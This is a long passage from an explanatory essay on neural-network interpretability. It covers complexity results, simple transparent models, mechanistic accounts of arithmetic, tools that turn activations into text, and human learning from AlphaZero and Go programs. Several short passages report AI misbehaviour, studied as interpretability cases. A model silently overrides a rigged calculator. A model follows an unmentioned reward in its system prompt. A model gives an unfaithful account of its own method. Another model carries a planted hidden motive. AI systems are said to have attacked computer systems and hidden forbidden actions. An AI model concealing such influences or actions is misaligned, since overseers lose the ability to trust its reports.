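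Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, investigated whether a cleverer method could avoid this explosion. They compared neural networks with two kinds of model that people usually consider easy to interpret, weighted sums and decision trees:

| Question about the model | Weighted sum | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
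| Are these facts a sufficient reason? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| What is the shortest sufficient reason? | Easy | Hard | Harder still |
| What is the smallest change that would reverse the decision? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| How many applicants with these facts would it approve? | Hard | Easy | Hard |

"Easy" means that the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The hard problems are at least as hard as every problem in NP, a large class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP cannot be solved quickly. This belief is written P ≠ NP, where P is the class of problems that computers can solve quickly.

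With a weighted sum, the bank can rank the facts by how strongly they counted against Anna and go down the list until the remaining facts can't reverse the decision. With a network, the importance of one fact depends on the others, so a ranking isn't enough. More surprisingly, the shortest reason for a decision tree's answer is also hard to compute, even though anyone can follow the tree from question to question. Barceló and colleagues accept that computing time is only a stand-in for how well people understand a model.

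Researchers who study the inside of networks face similar problems. They often look for a circuit, a small part of the network that produces a behaviour on its own. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, found that many versions of this search are hard, even if an approximate answer will do. Some less ambitious versions are easy. For example, a program can switch off neurons one at a time until the output changes, then restore the last one. The remaining neurons produce the same output and include at least one necessary neuron, but they may also include thousands of unnecessary ones.

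Leaving something out of an explanation can be harder to justify than putting it in. The bank can prove that age affects the network's decisions by finding two applicants who differ only in age and get different decisions. To prove that age never matters, it has to rule out every such pair. Simas shows that this check is hard in general, even for one input.

All of these results are about the worst case. They imply that any method will be slow on some networks, but not that it will be slow on the networks people actually train. They also leave largely open how hard it is to find an explanation that is slightly longer than the shortest one and just as useful.

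They also still hold after a recent upheaval in the theory. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many other results about hard problems. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some combination of true and false values for *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. There are 2^*n* combinations to try, and under the hypothesis the time needed by any method would also grow exponentially with *n*. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method that takes less than exponential time.

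Neither Barceló and colleagues nor Adolfi and colleagues rely on that hypothesis. Both assume P ≠ NP, which is still an open question. Adolfi and colleagues also assume that certain searches stay slow even when the thing being sought is small. The Exponential Time Hypothesis used to be a reason to believe this, so the assumption has lost some support, but the new algorithm doesn't refute it.

The algorithm also doesn't make any explanation easier to find in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's version tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

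Even a fast method for solving every problem in NP might not give people explanations they can understand. *Complexity and Explainable AI* (2023) imagines using such a method to find the smallest circuit for the travelling salesman problem, and points out that people would have no idea why the circuit worked. The computer scientist Ryan Williams replied that the same method could find the shortest proof that the circuit worked and answer other questions about it. A computer could check the proof, but Williams admitted that people might not understand it. They could get an answer to any question they thought of asking about the circuit and still not know which questions to ask.

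### Rudin's case for simple models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks the bank should replace its network instead of trying to explain it. She argued in 2019 that for important decisions about people, a simple model is often about as accurate as an opaque one. She also objected to explaining an opaque model with a simpler one that imitates it, because people will sometimes get a false reason unless the imitation is perfect, in which case nobody would need the original.

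Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Rudin and her colleagues wrote a program that searches for the best short list of rules. Using records from Florida, it predicted that a person would be arrested again within two years in three cases:

- The person is a man aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences.
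- The person has more than three previous offences.

These rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, though both were right only about two-thirds of the time. But a judge can see exactly what the rules take into account and argue with it. For instance, many people would think it unfair that the rules depend on age and sex.

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which teams had to build an opaque model of who repays home loans and then explain it. Rudin's team found that a transparent model did about as well and submitted that instead. If a transparent model would also do about as well for Anna's bank, the bank could use one and tell her precisely why it refused her, because the reason would be part of the model.

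Rudin and her colleagues have suggested that this happens because many different models predict about equally well when the outcome depends a lot on chance, as it does with crime and debt. The more such models there are, the more likely one of them is to be simple. A network trained on the same records may be complicated only because nothing in its training favoured simplicity, like the grids that missed Wolfram's simple solution.

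Her evidence comes mostly from tables of data in which every column already means something, such as income or number of arrests. Her conclusion has not held up as well for photographs, speech and language. A single pixel means almost nothing, so a short rule about pixels can't recognize a face, and nobody has written a short list of rules that translates or plays Go as well as a large network. Similarly, in Schwartz's top quark example, the few measurements that physicists extracted never did as well as the network.

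Rudin's group has built networks that classify pictures and show which parts of training pictures they used for comparison. For a picture of a bird, such a network might match the head or wing to that of another bird. In the group's tests, these networks were nearly as accurate as ordinary ones. A birdwatcher can check whether the two heads really look alike. But an ordinary deep network still calculates how similar they are, and the birdwatcher can't tell whether the result depends on the shape of the beak, the colour of the feathers or something in the background.

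## Can the reasoning inside a neural network be put into words?

Rudin's group built its bird classifiers so that people could follow part of what the classifiers do. Other researchers have examined the inside of networks that nobody designed to be readable, looking for steps that a person could describe.

### Adding on a dial

Their best-known success is explaining how a small transformer adds. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 whenever the total is 113 or more. For example, 60 + 80 gives 140 − 113 = 27. After training on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, it also got nearly all the others right. Neel Nanda then worked out its method from the weights, and anyone who remembers school trigonometry can follow that method.

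Picture a dial marked with 113 steps. The network places each number *n* at step 14*n*, going round as many times as necessary:

- 60 lands on step 49, because 14 × 60 = 840, which is seven full turns and 49 steps.
- 80 lands on step 103, because 14 × 80 = 1,120, which is nine full turns and 103 steps.
- Together they make 152 steps, or one full turn and 39 steps.
- The number that belongs on step 39 is 27, because 14 × 27 = 378, which is three full turns and 39 steps.

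The network stores each position as a cosine and a sine, which give the point's distance across and up from the centre of the dial. These are −0.91 and 0.41 for 60, and 0.85 and −0.53 for 80. Two formulas from school give the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

- cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y* = (−0.91 × 0.85) − (0.41 × −0.53) = −0.56
- sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y* = (0.41 × 0.85) + (−0.91 × −0.53) = 0.83

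Those are the cosine and sine of step 39. The network now scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer's place on the dial and step 39. The correct answer, 27, is at step 39 and scores 1, the maximum. But 19 is at step 40 and scores 0.998.

To tell them apart, the network uses four more dials, which place *n* at steps 35*n*, 41*n*, 42*n* and 52*n*. On the first of these, 19 is almost opposite 27 and scores −0.99. If all five dials count equally, 27 gets a total of 5 and 19 gets about 1.4.

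Nanda and colleagues tested this account, which implies that the network needs only the five dials, by removing patterns from its output. Removing any one of the dials made the results much worse, while removing any other pattern of the same kind did no harm. Removing everything except the five dials reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest was mostly noise. The researchers also replaced 433 of the network's 512 neurons with short formulas made of sines and cosines. The loss rose by only 3%, and the network got just as many sums right.

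The account also explained why the network improved suddenly during training. The network soon got every training pair right, but it kept failing on new pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data, when it began getting those right too. The researchers measured how much the network relied on the dials and found that it had been building them gradually since about pass 1,400. Its performance on new pairs jumped when it shed the answers it had memorized.

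This explanation is short and faithful. The network turns numbers into angles, adds the angles and picks the answer that fits best on all five dials. But finding it took a lot of work by hand, and one layer wasn't properly explained until Yip and colleagues did so a year later. The explanation also doesn't apply to every network that does the same task. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention can learn a different method.

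Another advantage for the researchers was that people already knew about sines and cosines. If the network had used mathematics that nobody had invented, Nanda might have studied the same weights without understanding them.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tried to trace the reasoning of a much larger network, the commercial language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Single neurons in such models often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network to imitate the first using parts that are easier to name. They called these parts features and named each one by looking at the texts that activate it. They then drew a graph showing which features contributed to an answer.

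For the sum 36 + 59, the graph shows two parallel paths. One makes a rough estimate, something like "something near 36 plus something near 60 is about 92". The other uses only the last digits to determine that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5, and the model never carries a 1.

The model also used the last-digit feature when nobody had asked it to add. For example, the feature became active when the model had to predict the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995.

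When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it gave the method children learn at school: 6 and 9 make 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. That explains well why the answer is right, but it doesn't describe how the model found it. Presumably the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, and learned separately how to add. Anyone who hopes to learn from a model by talking to it, as Kim and colleagues do, has to consider that its explanations may not describe what it actually does.

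The graphs can also be wrong, since they describe the imitation rather than the original. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) discusses how Lindsey and colleagues tested another graph against the original model. Lindsey's team asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph showed a "Texas" feature becoming active on the way to "Austin". When they suppressed this feature and put in one for California, the original model answered "Sacramento". A false explanation would probably have failed this test. But the features still came from the imitation, and each graph takes a lot of human effort.

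Lindsey and colleagues say their tools gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the graph captured only part of what the model did. The rest of the prompts may need better tools or may have no explanation of this kind, and we can't tell which from the failures alone.

### A bag of small rules

The graph for 36 + 59 doesn't show how the rough path arrives at "about 92". In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined arithmetic neuron by neuron in several language models with openly available weights. They found what they call a bag of heuristics rather than a general method for adding or subtracting. Each important neuron responds to a simple pattern in the numbers and makes the answers that fit that pattern more likely.

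Suppose a model has to add 47 and 38. One neuron activates when the sum is from 80 to 99 and raises the score of every number in that range. Another does the same for 70 to 89. A third activates when the last digits are 7 and 8, and raises the score of every number ending in 5. The correct answer, 85, gets a boost from all three neurons, while 75, 82 and 95 each get a boost from only two.

The researchers sorted the neurons into a few types, such as those that respond to a range of numbers or to a last digit. Switching off the neurons that matched a given sum lowered accuracy on that sum more than switching off the same number of other important neurons. The rules accounted for most, but not all, of the models' accuracy. A model needs a couple of hundred such neurons in each of its later layers.

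A list of hundreds of small rules can be a faithful explanation, since it describes what the model does and passes the same kind of test as the dials. Each rule is also easy to understand. But nobody can keep the whole list in mind, and someone who wants to know why the model got a particular sum wrong needs the list, or at least a computer that can search it.

A person can keep in mind the general principle that many neurons each add support for certain answers, and the right answer usually gets the most support. This explanation leaves out detail, but someone who knows it would expect the model to do badly with numbers much larger than those in its training data, because fewer rules would apply. Someone who believed Claude's account of carrying the 1 would not expect this.

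The list may also have a shorter description that the researchers didn't look for. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark examined some of the same models and concluded that they add by combining angles, much as Nanda's network does. The two accounts may partly describe the same thing, though they sound incompatible. If a neuron responds to every tenth number, one researcher can call it a rule about last digits and another a wave that repeats every ten numbers. A single formula for the wave covers all ten last digits, so a reader who knows trigonometry has less to remember.

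### Human ideas inside a chess program

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so their arithmetic may be a poor guide to whether machines think in concepts people would recognize. AlphaZero, however, learned chess only by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) searched the network for human concepts.

The researchers began with concepts that people had already turned into numbers, such as the value of each side's pieces or the safety of the king. Many came from Stockfish, a chess program whose programmers had built them in. For each concept, the researchers looked for a weighted sum of AlphaZero's activations, called a probe, that matched the concept's value over a large set of positions. They then checked the probe on new positions.

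Many of the probes worked well on the trained network. According to Nanda and colleagues, most of the concepts they tested for appeared between 10,000 and 30,000 steps into training, and AlphaZero reinvented much of human opening theory between steps 25,000 and 60,000. So a machine that had never seen a human game came to represent many of the concepts that chess teachers talk about. This counts against the idea that a machine learning on its own will form only alien concepts.

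But a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the concept. Age is one of the twenty facts in the loan network, so a probe could probably recover Anna's age from the first layer, even if age had no effect on her score. The Texas experiment gave stronger evidence of use, because the answer changed when the researchers changed the feature.

A search for human concepts would also have missed any concept that AlphaZero had learned but no player had ever thought of, because there would have been no numbers to match it with. The probes weren't perfect either, and the part they missed could be noise or the difference between AlphaZero's concept of a safe king and ours. Other researchers, including some of McGrath's colleagues, later looked for concepts that players lacked and tried to teach them.

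### Explanations that fail on new inputs

An explanation of a network can look right on every example researchers try and still fail on others. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) deliberately produced such failures in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained small transformers on strings of brackets, in which every bracket must close in the right order, as in ([ ]) but not ([ )].

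Next they simplified the network's internal states, for instance by keeping only the few directions in which the activations varied most. Researchers often do this to make pictures of those states. On strings like those in training, the simplified network behaved almost exactly like the original. The two agreed less often on new kinds of string, such as those with brackets nested more deeply than in training. Sometimes only the original got the answer right. In other cases the simplified network did better, which would lead people who judged the original by it to trust the original too much.

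Names for single neurons have the same weakness. In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in the language model BERT. A neuron's sentences often seemed to share an obvious theme, but the theme seemed to change when the researchers used a different collection of texts. Šekrst and Geld recall a similar warning from OpenAI researchers, who in 2023 used one language model to label the neurons of another. A label may fit the test data because it names something that usually accompanies what the neuron responds to, and then fail when the data change.

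Nanda and colleagues avoided this problem by running their network on all 12,769 pairs. No one can run a language model on every possible input. The best available substitute is to use the explanation to predict what a change inside the network will do, then make the change and check the result.

### Turning activations into text

Labelling features and drawing graphs takes so long that researchers have begun training language models to interpret activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a model that takes in another model's activations and a question about them, then answers in ordinary language. It learns from tasks with known answers, such as guessing the words that came just before or after, or answering questions about instructions the other model had received. It is then tested on different tasks, such as finding a secret word that the other model has learned to hide.

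Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found that rewording a question could raise or lower the scores of oracles they had trained by 10%. When asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle produced a made-up story about a memorable brand name. Their fairly basic training method probably made this worse. Readers get little help in spotting such inventions because, as *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out, an oracle's answer is a plain sentence with no sign of how certain it is.

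Oracles also need training questions with known answers, but usually no one knows what an activation means. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid this problem with a tool made from two copies of the model they want to read. The first copy turns an activation into a few short paragraphs. The second receives only those paragraphs and tries to reconstruct the original activation. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original.

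They score the tool by comparing its error with the error from always guessing the average activation. If the average squared error is 10 for that guess and 3 for the tool, the tool scores 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. The versions for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so by this measure the text loses between a fifth and two-fifths of the variation between activations.

This training doesn't require the paragraphs to be readable, and in some early runs they turned into garbled text while the score kept rising. The researchers therefore asked Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text, and started both copies off with its summaries. This alone brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. But the tool therefore begins with one model's guesses about what goes on inside models, and the researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown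 biases.

Paraphrasing the finished paragraphs, shuffling them or translating them into French lowered the score only a little, so the second copy seems to rely mostly on their ordinary meaning rather than on a secret code.

### A carrot, a rabbit and a rigged calculator

The researchers tried the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 with a poem that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had written more, the tool's text mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text and also changed related words such as "carrot" and "habit". They turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model then ended the poem differently, with a line such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

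In another case, Claude had to solve an arithmetic problem with a calculator tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to give 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The text suggested that Claude had worked out 491 while reading the problem and then relied on that answer. An independently made graph of features supported this, showing that a feature for "ends in 91" was active before Claude called the tool and outweighed the tool's answer.

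The text also contains many made-up claims. The text for a passage about Korean historical records, for example, wrongly stated that the passage named a particular chronicle. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the text for neighbouring words. But the share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Anthropic advises people to read the text for its themes and confirm anything important by another method. Anyone can check claims about the passage by reading it, but claims about the model's reasoning are much harder to confirm.

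### Identifying and describing

Šekrst and Geld think the test measures the wrong thing. If the second copy recovers the right activation, the text contained enough information to identify it but may still describe it wrongly. Similarly, a postman asked to take a parcel to "the doctor at number 9" will find the right woman even if she is a dentist, because the address is enough to identify her.

The tool's results suggest that this happens. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted true claims from the text, the reconstructions got worse. Deleting false claims also did more damage when the claims were related to the passage than when they were unrelated. A wrong claim about a Korean chronicle can help the second copy because it still indicates that the passage is about Korean history.

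Experiments like the one with the mouse are better evidence because they don't depend on the score, but people can still disagree about what they show. In one such experiment, the system prompt offered a reward for even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Claude nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers edited the text to say that even numbers were penalized and changed the activation to match, Claude gave odd numbers much more often. They took this as evidence that the text had captured the model's belief about the situation. Šekrst and Geld reply that the activation might equally be a representation of the instructions, or just a tendency to give a certain kind of answer. The edit would have had the same effect in either case.

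For some purposes, such as investigating a model, a false lead does little harm if someone checks it afterwards. Anthropic gave an AI investigator a version of Claude with a hidden motive that led to dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Without access to the data that had taught the model this motive, the investigator found it in 12 to 15% of attempts with the new tool and in less than 3% with other tools.

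But the text can't replace an account like the one of the five dials. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their tool describes what an activation contains at one point, but can't yet show what procedure the model follows. Applied to 60 + 80 in Nanda's network, such a tool might correctly predict that the answer will be 27 without revealing anything about angles. The tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested had much the same problem, since their descriptions mentioned causes and effects but rarely connected them.

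The tool also takes too much computation to run on the whole of a long conversation, because it writes about 500 words or parts of words for every activation. Other methods give only a list of words for each layer. Anthropic's "Jacobian lens" produces this list by estimating how small changes in an activation would affect what comes later, averaged over many places in many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some of those places add so much noise that they spoil the average. Their improved version works mostly by learning which places to ignore.

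### Why Anthropic changed its aim

In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compared the goal of interpretability research to a very precise MRI scan that would fully reveal how a model works inside. On 3 December 2026 the company's interpretability team announced a different goal in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team used to aim to fully understand networks by breaking them into parts and describing how these interact, but it now concentrates on work that could make AI safer immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

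Part of the reason is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while turning activations into text is going better. Anthropic already uses tools of this kind to monitor its models, though Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The work has also become more urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve far more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so people learn less by reading what it writes. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and people need to find out why.

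Nanda, who took apart the addition network, leads Google DeepMind's team, which had already made a similar change. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he and his colleagues explain that they no longer prioritize ambitious reverse-engineering of large networks and instead work on problems whose solutions they can measure.

These decisions are good evidence for the weak form of the pessimistic view, that people won't understand these machines in the time available. They are much weaker evidence for the strong form, that no full theory is possible, because a team that has to explain last week's incident can't wait for a full theory even if one is possible.

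Some researchers still want the full theory. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that the field keeps finding circuits that are both simpler and more rigorously faithful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata goes further and argues that researchers misread the evidence that networks were tangled. A famous neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and almost no neuron in that network's last layer made sense. Cammarata mainly blames flaws in the network's design and says poor tools made the problem look worse. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same training data and network size, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

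Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, but others have also had some success with single neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons in language models by what activated them and what they added to the output. These neurons usually detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though not as well as programs trained on labelled examples.

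If Cammarata is right, researchers won't need an imitation of the network to find parts they can name, but they would still have to explain how the parts work together. A large model has millions of neurons, and the models Nikankin and colleagues studied needed hundreds of them just to add two numbers.

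## Have people learned what machines know?

People can learn from a machine by studying its answers, without examining its neurons, and then try new cases alone. Several researchers have measured how much people learn this way, and how much more they learn when they are also given an explanation.

### One minute of chick sexing

A famous experiment on this kind of learning was about sorting chicks by sex and involved no machine. Egg producers want to separate male chicks from females before paying to feed them, but day-old chicks look almost alike. An expert opens the chick's vent, glances for about half a second at a bump the size of a pinhead, and decides. Professionals can sort 1,000 chicks an hour this way. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that many of them say they often have no idea how they do it. Their skill sounds like Polanyi's example of recognizing a friend's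 face.

Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, reduced much of the skill to one sheet of instructions. They watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the important part in each of 18 pictures. They noticed that the bump was rounded in males and flat or pointed in females. The sheet, written for beginners, described where to find the bump and which shapes to look for, and took about a minute to read.

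They tested the sheet on 36 students and university staff. Those who read it sorted 60.5% of the pictures correctly before reading it and 84% after. A second group, who took the test twice without reading anything, went from 59% to 54%. Five professionals scored 72%. After reading the sheet, the beginners also tended to make mistakes on the same pictures as the professionals, which they had hardly done before. This suggests that the sheet described much of what the professionals were responding to.

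But the beginners hadn't become better than the professionals. The pictures came from an article about rare and difficult types. At work, professionals normally press on a live chick to see how the bump changes, and they are right more than 98% of the time. The researchers also hadn't divided the beginners into the two groups at random. The groups came from different universities, though they began at about the same level.

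The professionals said it took them about two and a half months to reach 95% accuracy, and then years to learn the rare types. Biederman and Shiffrar suspect that experts recognize each of these types by different clues. If so, the skill is a short rule that works for most chicks, plus a long list of exceptions. People can learn the rule from a minute's reading, but they might need an album of pictures to learn the exceptions.

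Some of the experts could partly describe what they did, telling the researchers that males were "round" and females "pointy". But none remembered seeing a simple diagram during training, because they had learned by sorting live chicks and having an expert check the results. The skill may have seemed impossible to explain partly because hardly anyone had tried.

### Men's eyes and women's eyes

Neural networks have skills like this that no person had before. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a network on photographs of the retina (the layer at the back of the eye) from more than 280,000 patients. Given one photograph of a man's eye and one of a woman's, the network could tell which was which about 97% of the time. Eye doctors couldn't do this and didn't know which features of the photographs the network was using.

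Parsa Delavari, Ipek Oruc and colleagues looked for the answer in a 2023 study. They trained their own network, studied images that highlighted the parts of each photograph it relied on, and listed 14 possible differences between men's and women's eyes. Nine seemed real when they measured them in new photographs, and five of those held up in another set. On average, for example, men's retinas had longer blood vessels with more branches and were darker around the point where the optic nerve leaves the eye.

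The researchers taught these differences to 26 eye doctors. Before the lesson they did no better than guessing, and afterwards they did much better. So the doctors learned to see differences that people knew about only because a network had detected them first.

Four of the nine differences that looked real at first failed the second check, and a teacher who had skipped that check would have taught them to the doctors. The study shows that the other five differences exist in eyes, but not that the network uses them, and the network may use others that nobody has noticed. Each of the five is only a difference between averages, so a doctor who has learned them all will still make many mistakes.

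### Learning from a perfect table

Chess players could learn from an even better source, Ken Thompson's tables of endings, which contain no mistakes. Soon after the table for queen against rook had defeated two masters in Toronto, the American grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could win this ending against it within 50 moves. He started from a position that a perfect player would win in 31, and failed. After studying the ending for a couple of weeks, he tried again from an equally difficult position and captured the rook on the fiftieth move. He had learned enough to win, but he still needed 19 more moves than a perfect player would.

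In the 1980s Donald Michie and John Roycroft, a British expert on endings, worked on a harder case. Chess books had taught since 1851 that a king and knight could draw against a king and two bishops by reaching a certain position near the corner. Thompson's calculations showed that the bishops nearly always win, though winning can take 66 moves. Roycroft could divide the win into phases, but neither he nor Michie's group found a set of rules that let a player win reliably.

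The British grandmaster John Nunn had more success with other endings. In the 1990s he wrote three books based on the tables, picking out instructive positions and explaining the ideas behind the moves. He studied examples until he saw a pattern, as experts ordinarily do. He could use the tables to find his mistakes but not to generate principles, so he could find only the principles he could think of himself.

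### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), including Been Kim, searched AlphaZero for concepts that players lacked. Earlier researchers had searched it for concepts that players already had, but this team couldn't start from a list of known concepts.

They started from AlphaZero's plans. Before it moves, AlphaZero compares many possible continuations and prefers one. The researchers took the network's activations at each step of the preferred line and of a line it had rejected. They then looked for a set of weights *v* that gave the preferred line a higher score at every step *t*:

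*v* · *z*⁺(*t*) ≥ *v* · *z*⁻(*t*)

Here *z*⁺ stands for the activations in the preferred line and *z*⁻ for those in the rejected one. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. Suppose there are only three activations. In the preferred line they are (5, 2, 1) and then (6, 2, 3), and in the rejected line (3, 2, 4) and then (2, 3, 3). The weights (1, 0, 0) are enough, because 5 is more than 3 and 6 is more than 2. So whatever the first activation represents may be the reason for the plan. The researchers preferred solutions like this one, in which most weights are zero, and compared each plan with several rejected lines to reduce the number of accidental matches. A plan can also aim to avoid something, and then the preferred line has to score lower.

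Most of the results were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice. First they checked whether a concept could be taught to another network, an early version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions involving the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. Then they checked whether the weights matched patterns in AlphaZero's games better than patterns in grandmasters' games, which removed 27.1% of the rest and left about 17 of every 1,000 candidates. A concept that passes the second test is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, but some grandmaster may still have thought of it.

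The pupils were among the best players in the world. The earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept before the lesson and four new ones after it. In the lesson, the grandmasters went through the first set of puzzles again with AlphaZero's moves and some of its calculations. Nobody named or described the concepts for them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

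| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

The players couldn't have done this by remembering answers, because the later puzzles were new, and the researchers had assigned puzzles to the two sets at random. But the design doesn't rule out that practice helped in a more general way. Anyone who has just seen a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions may start looking for slow, surprising moves, whatever concept is behind them. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but think it is less likely with players who look for surprising moves all the time. That is reasonable, although one of these players had missed all twelve puzzles at first.

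A comparison group would have helped. The researchers used one when they taught the networks. They trained some networks on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and those networks improved much less. With the grandmasters, they could have shown some players solutions that involved other concepts. But they had only four grandmasters and very little of their time, so they chose to try more concepts instead. They call the result a proof of concept.

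### A bishop that goes to e3 the long way

In one puzzle, the grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on e3, a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, inviting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. This takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens the protection around Black's king. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of the four after it.

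Players already know that provoking a weakness can be useful. Schut and colleagues think AlphaZero combines familiar ideas in a new way and isn't held back by rules of thumb such as protecting the king early. They describe the concept as a mixture of improving one's own pieces, restricting the opponent's and exploiting weaknesses. That description would fit many good moves, and they admit it may not capture the whole idea. So even if the grandmasters learned the concept, nobody has put it into words that would let a club player use it.

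A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before being taught another concept, which involved valuing space more than lost pawns, but missed it in a similar puzzle afterwards. Players also often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a different one. The researchers suspect that they fell back on old habits. These players may have learned more than their scores show without yet trusting it.

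*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, suggests a different reason why the grandmasters missed moves: strong players often know an idea and see it in the position, but reject it because they overlook a crucial move several steps later. In the bishop puzzle, the solution depends on whether one pawn has moved one square. If the post is right, some mistakes that seem to show a missing concept are really errors in calculation, which teaching concepts would not fix.

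### Go after the programs came out

Go is a much larger test, because nearly all professionals began studying with superhuman programs at about the same time. When AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, professionals could see only its moves. From October 2017 they could download programs such as Leela Zero, which estimate the chance of winning after any move and show how the game might continue.

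Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, examined whether Go players learn from seeing a program's moves or from seeing its analysis. They used a strong program to evaluate 1.3 million moves played by Korean professionals between 2014 and 2020. For each move, they calculated how much lower the chance of winning was after the player's choice than after the program's. The gap averaged 3.5 percentage points. It changed little when players could see AlphaGo's moves, but narrowed once they could download programs that showed their analysis.

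Shin and colleagues conclude that people learn from a program's reasoning rather than its moves alone. But the programs show only numbers and likely continuations, which are closer to Thompson's table than to a reason, and the player has to work out why one move is better than another. The programs also let people practise all day against an opponent that marks every mistake, and this practice alone could explain the improvement.

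The programs very probably caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* describes another study by Shin's group, in which Go players serving in the Korean army without access to the programs didn't improve significantly, while their peers with access did. It also cites work by Choi and colleagues, who found that players' moves improved by about two percentage points in less than two years and then levelled off. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

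### Did the players understand or copy?

A Go player can improve a great deal by memorizing the moves a program plays most often. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that professionals have chosen the same moves as Go programs much more often since 2017, and suggests that people are copying the machines' solutions and passing them on. Go players were following the advice of authorities long before that. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, describes an opening move that disappeared from professional games after Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, criticized it in 1996. Players who used the move had been winning a respectable share of their games.

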